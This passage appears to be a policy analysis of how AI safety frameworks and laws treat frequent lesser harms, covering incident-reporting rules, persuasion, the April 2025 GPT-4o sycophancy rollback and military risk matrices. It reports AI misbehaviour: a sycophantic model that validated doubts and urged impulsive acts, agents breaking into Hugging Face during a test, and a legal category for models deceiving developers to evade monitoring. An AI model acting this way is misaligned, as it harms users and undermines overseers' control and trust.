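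European law has had a more visible effect. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the new document includes harmful manipulation as one of its four categories, as the Code requires. OpenAI's commitments on manipulation are thin. It calls its approach exploratory, sets no tiers, and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. It also covers only the Code's four mandatory categories, although it could have added others from the Code's longer list. Neither the 50-person figure nor the open-ended European definition has so far led OpenAI to include common lesser harms.

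### Incident reports

Laws often require companies to report much smaller harms than the ones they must plan for. Under SB 53, a developer has to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", and a single injury can be enough. The term covers four situations:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and the result is death or bodily injury;
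- developers or users lose control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last situation requires no injury. But for ordinary harms, the cause matters more than the number of victims. If a chatbot working as usual encouraged a user to harm himself and he died, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the death, because no one had stolen the weights or lost control of the model.

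The law's July 2025 draft would have required reports of more incidents, including any unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if no one was hurt, and any loss of control that damaged property. Legislators later limited some of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm. This probably affects cases like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. No one is known to have been injured, so the break-in does not seem to qualify as a loss of control under the final law. It might have qualified under the draft if Hugging Face's losses counted as property damage.

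Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition does not list qualifying conduct, so the death of the chatbot user could be reportable in the EU. The company would first have to judge whether the conversations had contributed to the death, which is often difficult.

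| Law | Risks a developer must assess | Smallest injury that can require a report | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | One bodily injury, if it results from unauthorised access to weights or loss of control | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours |
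| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Systemic risks, with no figure | Serious harm to one person's health, if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (10 for a death) |

In the three states, a danger of imminent death or serious physical injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours, and the developer must then alert a suitable authority such as the police.

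A low reporting threshold appeals to regulators because reporting one injury costs a company little, while testing and safeguards against every possible injury could cost a great deal. But a report does not oblige the company to do anything about similar cases in future, as including the hazard in its framework would. The public also learns little from individual reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027. New York's first such summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

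OpenAI's incident response plan is broader than any of these duties. It covers many kinds of safety incident, and staff decide afterwards which ones the company must report. OpenAI may therefore hold records of lesser harms that no regulator sees.

### Laws aimed at lesser harms

Several other laws apply to AI harms with one victim at a time, and the frontier laws do not displace them. New York's law expressly adds its duties to those under other laws, and the version of the Illinois bill that the Illinois General Assembly published before final passage has the same clause. Neither gives an injured person a right to sue, so a victim would have to rely on other laws.

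California adopted most of its rules on specific harms separately from SB 53. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), its legislature passed more than a dozen other AI bills in the same session, some of which the governor vetoed. ZwillGen (2025) describes a similar division among the states, where some bills cover frontier models and others cover companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, a bill separate from the one that became law, tried to combine the two by pairing catastrophic-risk rules with child protection plans and incident reporting for chatbots.

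California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. For users they know to be minors, operators must give reminders at least every three hours to take a break and take measures against sexually explicit images. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Since November 2025, New York has required companion services to look for signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that the companion is not human.

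These chatbot laws each pick one hazard and prescribe a response to it, whereas the frontier laws ask companies to work out whether their models could cause severe harm at scale. Prescribing a response is simpler to enforce but only helps with hazards that someone has already noticed.

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish even one intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic AI-generated one. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. In the EU, new bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material will apply from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU added these bans to the AI Act, which will therefore contain both a broad definition of systemic risk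 and bans on particular lesser harms.

**Consumer protection.** The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry, including AI. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC explained in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness that an injury can be substantial if it does a small harm to a large number of people. Of the American rules described here, this one comes closest to how a safety engineer would measure harm, because high frequency can offset low severity. However, the FTC usually acts after a product is on the market and has no general power to require tests before release.

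In most US states, a person injured by a defective product can sue the manufacturer, even if no one else was hurt. Courts have not fully settled whether an AI chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether the chatbot was defective.

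The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and it drops the old directive's €500 minimum for property damage, which was a small severity cutoff. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 and has not introduced a replacement, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

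The revised directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as savings sent to a scammer who used a chatbot to write convincing messages. A fraud victim would therefore have to bring a claim under other national law or try to recover the money from the bank or the scammer.

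## How a hazard is left out of a framework, and which rules then apply

A company can leave a hazard out of its safety framework for reasons other than severity. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, so even a hazard that could kill millions of people can be left out. Other company rules, such as usage policies and routine safety tests, cover the hazards that are left out. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI later described in some detail how those other rules worked in that case.

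### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into Tracked Categories and Research Categories. For a Tracked Category, it tests each covered model before release and prepares safeguards in case a model reaches a threshold. Version 2 of its framework has three of them: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Research Categories are abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria, so OpenAI studies them and tries to develop better tests. To be tracked, a risk must be all of the following:

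- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model leads to harm of the size OpenAI calls severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of attacker, using tools such as those available in 2021.
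- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no workable remedy exists.

Four of the five criteria refer to severe harm, so a lesser harm automatically fails most of them. None of them is based on how often the harm occurs. The "net new" criterion comes closest, because an old kind of harm can count as new if AI makes it possible on a much larger scale.

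The table applies each filter separately. Each incident counts on its own, and "severe harm" means simply "the harm" in every column except severity. OpenAI decided the results for biological and nuclear weapons. The other two rows apply its criteria to hazards it has not publicly assessed in this way.

| Hazard | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | Result |
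|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a novice make a known biological weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tracked |
| Helping someone make a nuclear weapon | Yes | No | Yes | Uncertain | Yes | Research only |
| Automated scams that cost each victim $5,000 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Left out |
| Wrong drug doses in ordinary conversations | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful | Yes | Left out |

A nuclear explosion is about as severe as a single event can be, but the ability to help cause one is not in a Tracked Category. OpenAI leaves it out because it cannot test for the danger properly. Much of the necessary knowledge is classified, and the company says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also points to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse requests for help with nuclear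 weapons and tests whether they do.

Scams fail only OpenAI's severity criterion. The outcome is arguably new, because in 2021 a criminal needed a large staff to hold thousands of personal conversations at once, whereas a model can do this cheaply. The victim also feels the loss immediately. But OpenAI would have to add up 40 million scams of $5,000 each to reach $200 billion.

Wrong drug doses also fail the severity test, and perhaps the novelty test, since people could already find bad medical advice on websites in 2021. Chatbots may have made such errors more common, but OpenAI would need error rates for chatbots and websites to show this.

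Adding up the incidents wouldn't necessarily bring the drug-dose hazard into the framework. Suppose OpenAI counted all the deaths from wrong doses in a year and found 3,000. The total would be severe, but it wouldn't be instantaneous, because it would build up over twelve months, or irremediable, because OpenAI could correct the model after the first few deaths. Each death is immediate and irreversible, but a single death isn't severe by OpenAI's definition. A terrorist attack that kills thousands doesn't have this problem, because all the deaths belong to one event.

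The criteria also favour harms that have not yet happened. OpenAI notes that experience from past releases is an important source of information about existing risks, but that for new risks it may need strong safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". This is a sensible precaution for pandemics, but it means OpenAI can track a hazard with no recorded victims and leave out one that has already harmed many people.

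### Persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, had four tracked categories, including persuasion. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, as medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other three categories. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the framework without making it a Research Category.

OpenAI did not state which of the five criteria persuasion failed. It explained that the framework covers risks meeting "a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Applying the criteria one at a time suggests where the problem lay:

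- Plausibility is not much of an obstacle, since a model that put many parents off vaccination could cause thousands of measles deaths.
- OpenAI had already been measuring persuasion, though measuring how well a model persuades is easier than measuring the harm that results.
- The risk is arguably net new, because in 2021 nobody could afford to hold a personal conversation with each of ten million voters.
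- Severity depends on whether OpenAI adds up the effects of many conversations, since no single one is likely to cause thousands of deaths.
- The harm usually builds up slowly, and journalists, doctors and relatives have time to respond, so it's hard to call it instantaneous or irremediable.

OpenAI probably left persuasion out of its framework mainly because of the severity cutoff, since its explanation refers readers to its definition of severe harm. The criterion on speed and remedies would probably have excluded persuasion anyway.

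OpenAI also argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. It mentioned its work on a technical standard for recording where images and other media come from, and its support for state laws on the subject. The need for such solutions is a reason to work with others, but a weak reason to remove the category. OpenAI still tracks biology and cybersecurity, although it plans to support society-wide solutions there too, including pandemic preparedness and better cyberdefence policies.

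Experts disagreed about the decision. In their Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quoted an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI who thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service. He argued that the risk is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. His argument has some merit, because persuasion can also do good, and a persuasiveness score doesn't show which way a model will push people. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for example, have found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories.

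Courtney Radsch, a researcher affiliated with Brookings and other institutes, objected that the decision ignores context. She said persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children or people who know little about AI. She was judging severity by the harm to one person, while OpenAI defines it by the number of people harmed. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might give risks a lower priority just as their models were "inching up" on them. GPT-4o's rating fits her description, but a medium rating had never held back a release, so the change removed a test and a published score but no barrier to release.

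In September 2025, Google instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm at severe scale. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to write a safety case and get an internal governance body to accept it.

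Google noted that harm from manipulation develops more slowly than harm from other kinds of misuse, and that society can defend itself. Both features make persuasion a poor fit for OpenAI's criteria, which use speed and the availability of remedies to decide whether to track a risk at all. Google used them only to decide how much to spend on protecting the model's weights, and concluded that very costly security was not justified. Two companies with the same view of persuasion could therefore make opposite decisions about whether to track it.

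Google and OpenAI also treat uncertain science differently. Google set a threshold for severe manipulation even though it calls the research "nascent" and the threshold exploratory. OpenAI requires tests that closely follow the harm before it tracks a risk. In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google exempted its exploratory levels for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from its rules on acceptable risk, but not the one for manipulation.

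European law may explain some of the difference. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament were unhappy with the latest draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which no longer required companies to test for disinformation and harm to democracy, only to consider doing so. The final Code, published that July, made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. Google signed it and added its threshold about ten weeks later, in a document that uses the AI Act's terms "systemic risk" and "high-impact capabilities". Google doesn't give the Code as a reason, so the timing is only suggestive.

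The Code clearly affected OpenAI, which listed harmful manipulation in its May 2026 framework for regulators. However, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three categories in that document. When it announced the document, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the Preparedness Framework still leaves out persuasion.

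The practical gap between the companies may be smaller than it appears in their documents. Google's manipulation threshold still requires severe harm, so a model that manipulated people in many small ways might never reach it. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier for significant harm from weapons and misalignment, but not from manipulation.

### The rules outside the frameworks

A hazard left out of a company's framework still comes under other rules. For persuasion, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, lists the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. None of these involves measuring how persuasive a new model is before release.

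The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. It covers ordinary conversations as well as dangerous ones, and has no minimum severity. Flattery, bad advice and political manipulation can break its rules even if nobody is hurt. It is much broader than the framework, but it is a guide for training and judging models and sets no limit on how many violations are acceptable.

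Usage policies are conditions that customers accept, such as OpenAI's limits on political campaigning and Anthropic's bans on fraud and other misuse. If a business uses Anthropic's models to give consumers advice in a high-risk field such as health or law, Anthropic also requires that a qualified professional review the output and that the business disclose its use of AI. Companies enforce these policies by monitoring use and closing accounts. The policies work reasonably well when the user causes the harm. They are much less useful if a chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose, because the patient has not broken any rule.

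Google's AI Principles are more general still. Google first published them in 2018, and the 2025 version commits it to develop AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Read literally, this covers frequent moderate harms, because they are foreseeable. But Google gives no number for how far the benefits must outweigh the risks. In its safety framework, Google says its other responsibility practices address risks below the severe level and may lead to stricter safeguards than the framework requires.

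Under the September 2025 version of that framework, a model that reached no threshold posed an acceptable level of "severe risk". The April 2026 version changed "severe risk" to "risk". The surrounding text is still about significant and severe harm, so this may only be loose drafting, but a reader could now conclude that a model that passes the framework's tests is safe in general.

Companies also run routine safety tests and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany major releases. These tests usually measure how often a model does something wrong, such as answering a request it should refuse. Framework tests instead measure the most a model can do for a determined attacker. OpenAI runs them on a version that rarely refuses, with the strongest available settings, and treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. That ability matters most for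 a rare catastrophe, but the rate of bad answers is more informative for a common lesser harm and is closer to the frequency figure a safety engineer would want.

The table compares these rules with OpenAI's framework.

| Rules | Written threshold | Test before release | Power to block release | Oversight above the product team | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes, "High" and "Critical" | Yes, for every covered model | Yes | Safety Advisory Group, chief executive, board committee | The framework, plus results and reasoning for major releases |
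| OpenAI's routine safety tests | An internal "safety bar" | Yes | Yes for misuse; for model behaviour, only since May 2025 | No separate body described | System cards for big launches |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No, it describes good behaviour | Only for some of its rules | Not by itself | No separate body described | The whole document |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies | Lists of banned uses | No | No | Enforcement staff | The policies, and some reports on misuse |
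| Google's AI Principles | No | A general promise to test | Not stated | Human oversight in general terms | The principles |

The framework is stronger on every point, but its power to block a release is less firm than it looks. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board's safety committee can review the decision and ask for reports, and the board can reverse it. The framework does make warnings harder to ignore, because staff have to write one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, and OpenAI keeps a record of the group's reasoning.

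Developers may also publish no safety report for a model they don't consider frontier. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Bogen complained that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models. The exemption matters for lesser harms too, since a less advanced model can give bad advice to just as many people.

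The difference in force was clearest in August 2026, when OpenAI thought that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The Next Web put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face, so the framework was not the only reason for these steps. Still, it is hard to find a case in which a company accepted similar delays or overhead because a model flattered its users or gave poor medical advice.

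### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025, nine days after publishing version 2 of its framework, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model confirmed users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

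The cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several signals, and it thinks the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse.

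The update went through several checks before release:

- Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good.
- A small group of ordinary users tried the model in a comparison with the existing one, and seemed to like it.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to it. Some felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", though their concern was more with tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
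- Safety tests checked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, and also looked at answers on subjects such as suicide and health.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. When OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework earlier that month, it said it would continue to study the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effect on emotional well-being. Its researchers were working on problems related to sycophancy, including emotional reliance, but their work was not yet used in deciding whether to release a model.

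OpenAI then had to choose between the good scores and the testers' unease. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user comparison was a poor safeguard against this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had helped cause it, and a model trained to win users' approval tends to score well on that feedback.

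By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and users' reactions that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from the same week, says 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Suppose, as an invented rate, that the update led one user in a million to do something seriously harmful. Up to 500 people could then have been affected in those few days.

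The Preparedness Framework would almost certainly not have stopped the release. It applies to updates that have a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, and this one changed the model's personality more than its abilities. Even if OpenAI had run all the framework's tests, it would have been testing whether the model could help with weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.

The episode supports part of OpenAI's case for handling such hazards outside the framework. The company noticed the fault within days and could reverse it, whereas it could not reverse the release of a pathogen if someone used a model to carry one out. But flattery this obvious is easier to notice than most lesser harms. OpenAI admitted that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If a model slowly made some users more dependent on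 it, two days of monitoring would show very little.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as hallucination (stating false things as fact), deception, unreliability and problems with personality, as possible reasons to block a release, even if the evidence for them was only imperfect measurements or testers' judgement, and even if the user comparisons looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and describe known limitations when it announced even small updates. It acknowledged that its review of general model behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it already tracked.

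These promises closed much of the gap on two of the five points in the table, testing before release and the power to block a release, but did little about the other three. OpenAI did not say how much sycophancy would be too much, or assign that decision to a body above the product team. It also made the promises in a blog post, whereas changes to the Preparedness Framework go through the Safety Advisory Group and then to company leadership. Outsiders would find it harder to notice if OpenAI later relaxed the promises.

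OpenAI reported sycophancy results in its GPT-5 system card in August 2025. It had long tested for suicide and self-harm, and that October it announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide to the baseline safety tests for future models. The GPT-5.1 system card, published in November, included results for both new areas. OpenAI published the scores but didn't say what score would have stopped it from releasing the model.

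## How a risk matrix ranks hazards, compared with a cutoff

Safety engineers often use a risk matrix, a table that gives each hazard a priority based on its severity class and frequency class. An engineer using a matrix would include many of the hazards that the AI companies' frameworks leave out, such as wrong drug doses. But matrices also produce errors, some of them large.

### The US military's matrix

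The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) is the safety standard for American military systems. The department amended it in September 2023, and GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists the amended version as current. The 2012 text has four severity classes:

- Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant damage to the environment, or a loss of $10 million or more.
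- Critical: a permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant damage to the environment, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- Marginal: an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate damage to the environment, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: an injury or illness that costs no working days, minimal damage to the environment, or a loss below $100,000.

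One death is enough to put a hazard in the matrix's top severity class. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and the state AI laws start at more than 50. The gap in money is wider, with the top class starting at $10 million, compared with $1 billion in the state laws and at least $200 billion in OpenAI's definition.

The standard also has five probability levels, plus a sixth for hazards that engineers have eliminated. The mandatory text describes the levels in words, such as "will occur several times", and an appendix offers example figures. Frequent means a probability of at least 1 in 10, Probable 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, Occasional 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, Remote one in a million to 1 in 1,000, and Improbable anything lower. Each combination has a priority:

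| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The matrix rates a frequent marginal hazard Serious and an improbable catastrophic one only Medium. A machine that regularly gives workers injuries that keep them off work for a day or two therefore ranks above a machine that could kill someone but almost certainly never will. More oddly, the bottom row rates an improbable accident Medium whether it would kill a thousand people or make one person miss a day of work.

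Staff have to log and track every hazard they identify, including low-priority ones, and an official with the right authority has to accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the system's users must also formally agree. Engineers should eliminate the hazard if possible. Otherwise, they should change the design, then add protective features, then warning devices, and rely on signs, training and protective equipment only as a last resort.

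The labels can vary between organizations. The U.S. Air Force relabels the standard's Serious hazards as Medium in its rules for AEDC, a test complex in Tennessee, where a commander or director can accept them without consulting anyone outside the complex.

### The three rules

Let f_i be the number of times a year that hazard i causes harm, and s_i the severity of the harm each time. The three ways of treating the hazard are then:

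- Severity cutoff: keep hazard i only if s_i ≥ S*, where S* is the cutoff.
- Expected loss: rank hazards by f_i × s_i. The total for all of them is Σ f_i × s_i.
- Risk matrix: find the class that contains f_i and the class that contains s_i, and read the priority from the cell where they meet. Every pair (f, s) in the same cell gets the same priority.

On a chart with severity along the bottom and frequency up the side, both in powers of ten, a cutoff is a vertical line that excludes every hazard to its left. Hazards with equal expected loss lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, because a hazard ten times as severe has the same expected loss if it is a tenth as frequent. A risk matrix divides the chart into boxes, so the boundary between one priority and the next is a staircase that roughly follows one of these sloping lines.

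### Four hazards under each rule

Suppose that a product with 700 million users has four hazards. All the figures are invented.

- A: an accident that would kill 5,000 people, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 each year.
- B: a fault that kills 40 people a year, one at a time.
- C: bad financial advice that costs 500,000 people a year $2,000 each.
- D: an accident that would kill 80 people, with a chance of 1 in 500 each year.

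The table converts money into lives at about $13 million per death, the US Department of Transportation's figure. For the matrix, it counts events across all users in a year.

| Hazard | Cutoff of thousands of deaths | Cutoff of more than 50 deaths | Expected loss a year | Military matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kept | Kept | 0.5 deaths | Catastrophic and Remote: Serious |
| B | Left out | Left out | 40 deaths | Catastrophic and Frequent: High |
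| C | Left out | Left out | $1 billion, equivalent to 77 deaths | Negligible and Frequent: Medium |
| D | Left out | Kept | 0.16 deaths | Catastrophic and Occasional: High |

A cutoff like OpenAI's includes only A. Lowering it to the state laws' figure adds D, which has the smallest expected loss of the four. That still leaves out B and C, which together make up more than 99% of the expected loss. To include B by lowering the cutoff, a legislator would have to set it at a single death.

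A has a larger expected death toll than B only if f is above 0.008 (f × 5,000 > 40), or 1 in 125 a year, which is 80 times the assumed chance. At that rate, the accident would have an even chance of happening within about 87 years. Someone who accepts the original estimate could still put A first, but would have to regard each death in a disaster as more than 80 times as bad as a death on its own. The calculation also assumes that A would kill about 5,000 people, and a small chance of millions of deaths would change the result a great deal.

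The matrix rates each $2,000 loss in C as Negligible, so C can't be rated above Medium however often the loss happens. C therefore ranks below A, even though it costs about 150 times as much a year when a life is valued at $13 million.

C's rating can fall further if an analyst counts events per user. The chance that a given user loses $2,000 in a year is 1 in 1,400, which is Remote, and the matrix rates a Negligible and Remote hazard as Low. A problem that costs people $1 billion a year then has the lowest priority in the table. Over 50 years of use, the chance is about 1 in 28, which makes C Probable and returns it to Medium. The Department of Defense does not prescribe a unit. In an appendix, it suggests the life of one item, flight hours, missile firings or years of service, and asks staff to define the size of the fleet.

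The unit also affects the ratings of the fatal hazards. B kills one user in 17.5 million a year, so its likelihood per user is Improbable and its rating drops from High to Medium. A and D also become Medium, so an official using the matrix would see no difference between the three.

An analyst could also rank C higher. The standard defines a mishap as an unintentional "event or series of events" that causes harm. If all of a year's bad advice counts as one series, the loss is $1 billion, which is Catastrophic, and C becomes High. The single-incident condition in California's SB 53 raises a similar question about what counts as one event. The word "unintentional" also limits how far the matrix applies to the AI frameworks, because much of what they cover is deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist attack, and engineers did not design the matrix for that.

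### What is wrong with risk matrices

Ranked from highest to lowest expected loss, the four hazards are C, B, A, D. The matrix ties B and D for first place, followed by A and then C. Of the six possible pairs, it orders only one correctly (B above A). It ties B with D, although B's expected toll is 250 times as high, and reverses the other four pairs. The hazards were chosen to make a point, so this result is only weak evidence of how well matrices rank hazards in general, though the faults it shows are real.

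The best-known criticism is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), a mathematical study of tables like the military one. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, fewer than one in ten). A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe hazards tend to be rarer, following the matrix can be worse than choosing at random. AI hazards largely follow this pattern, since wrong answers are common and engineered pandemics have not happened.

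The reversals are easy to reproduce with the standard's own classes and example figures:

- A loss of $1.2 million with a chance of 1 in 80 is Critical and Probable, so it is High. The expected loss is $15,000.
- A loss of $900,000 with a chance of 1 in 2 is Marginal and Frequent, so it is Serious. The expected loss is $450,000.

The hazard with the lower priority is 30 times as costly. It falls just below the $1 million boundary, and its much higher frequency barely raises its priority because the top frequency class already begins at 1 in 10. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats a similar example from Cox, in which an earlier edition of the military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

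Some cells are also very wide. The Remote level covers a thousandfold range of probabilities, from one in a million to one in a thousand, while Probable and Occasional each cover a tenfold range. The top classes have no upper limit. One death and 5,000 deaths are both Catastrophic, and an event that happens once in ten years and one that happens 500,000 times a year are both Frequent. This matters less for a fleet of a few hundred aircraft than for a product with hundreds of millions of users, where many of the most important differences are inside the top classes and the matrix can't show them.

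Cox also proved a theorem about when a matrix can agree with a ranking by expected loss, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains in plain language. The theorem sets three modest conditions. Every hazard with the top priority should have a larger expected loss than every hazard with the lowest. A small increase in frequency or severity should not move a hazard straight from the lowest priority to the highest. Cells that cover similar amounts of risk should have the same priority. A matrix that meets these conditions must give the lowest priority to its entire lowest-frequency row and lowest-severity column, because those cells include hazards whose expected loss is close to zero.

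The military matrix passes the test on extremes when losses are measured with the standard's money figures. The smallest expected loss in any High cell is $10,000, from a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 million. The largest in any Low cell is just under $1,000, from an almost 1 in 100 chance of losing almost $100,000. But the theorem requires the Improbable row to be Low, and most of it is Medium.

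Changing that row to Low would be a mistake, because it would give the lowest priority to a hazard with a 1 in 2 million yearly chance of killing a billion people, which is an expected 500 deaths a year. Cox's theorem assumes that severity has a maximum, but the Catastrophic class has none, so no single priority is right for every hazard in that cell. This is a reasonable argument for handling the most severe AI hazards in a separate process, as the companies do, but not for ignoring the hazards in the rest of the table.

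Many practitioners still defend matrices. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda can produce misleading ratings with them. He values them because they make priorities more consistent, keep workshops on track and present complicated data simply. In a separate reply to critics, Talbot agrees with most of their findings but argues that these hold mainly within the scope of their studies. He says that examining a poorly defined matrix without its usual inputs does not show how well matrices work in practice, just as a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose does not show how people use the drug.

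Talbot is right that a group of experienced people would notice if a matrix ranked a $1 billion problem as Low. But that doesn't answer the 30-fold reversal, because the classes in that example are clearly defined and the inputs are exact. Neither side has much evidence on whether matrices improve decisions. Cox noted that little research had tested this, and Talbot relies mainly on professional experience.

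Better classes would remove much of the problem. Suppose every class covers one power of ten, with no open-ended class at the top, and a hazard's score is the sum of its frequency and severity exponents. B happens 40 times a year (10^1) and kills one person (10^0), so it scores 1. C happens 500,000 times a year (10^5), and $2,000 is worth about 0.00015 of a death (10^-4), so it also scores 1. A scores −4 + 3 = −1, and D scores −3 + 1 = −2. These scores rank the hazards by expected loss, except that B and C tie. Hazards with the same score can still differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss, but the errors in the original table are much larger. The standard allows tailored classes if the department formally approves them.

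### Curves of frequency against deaths

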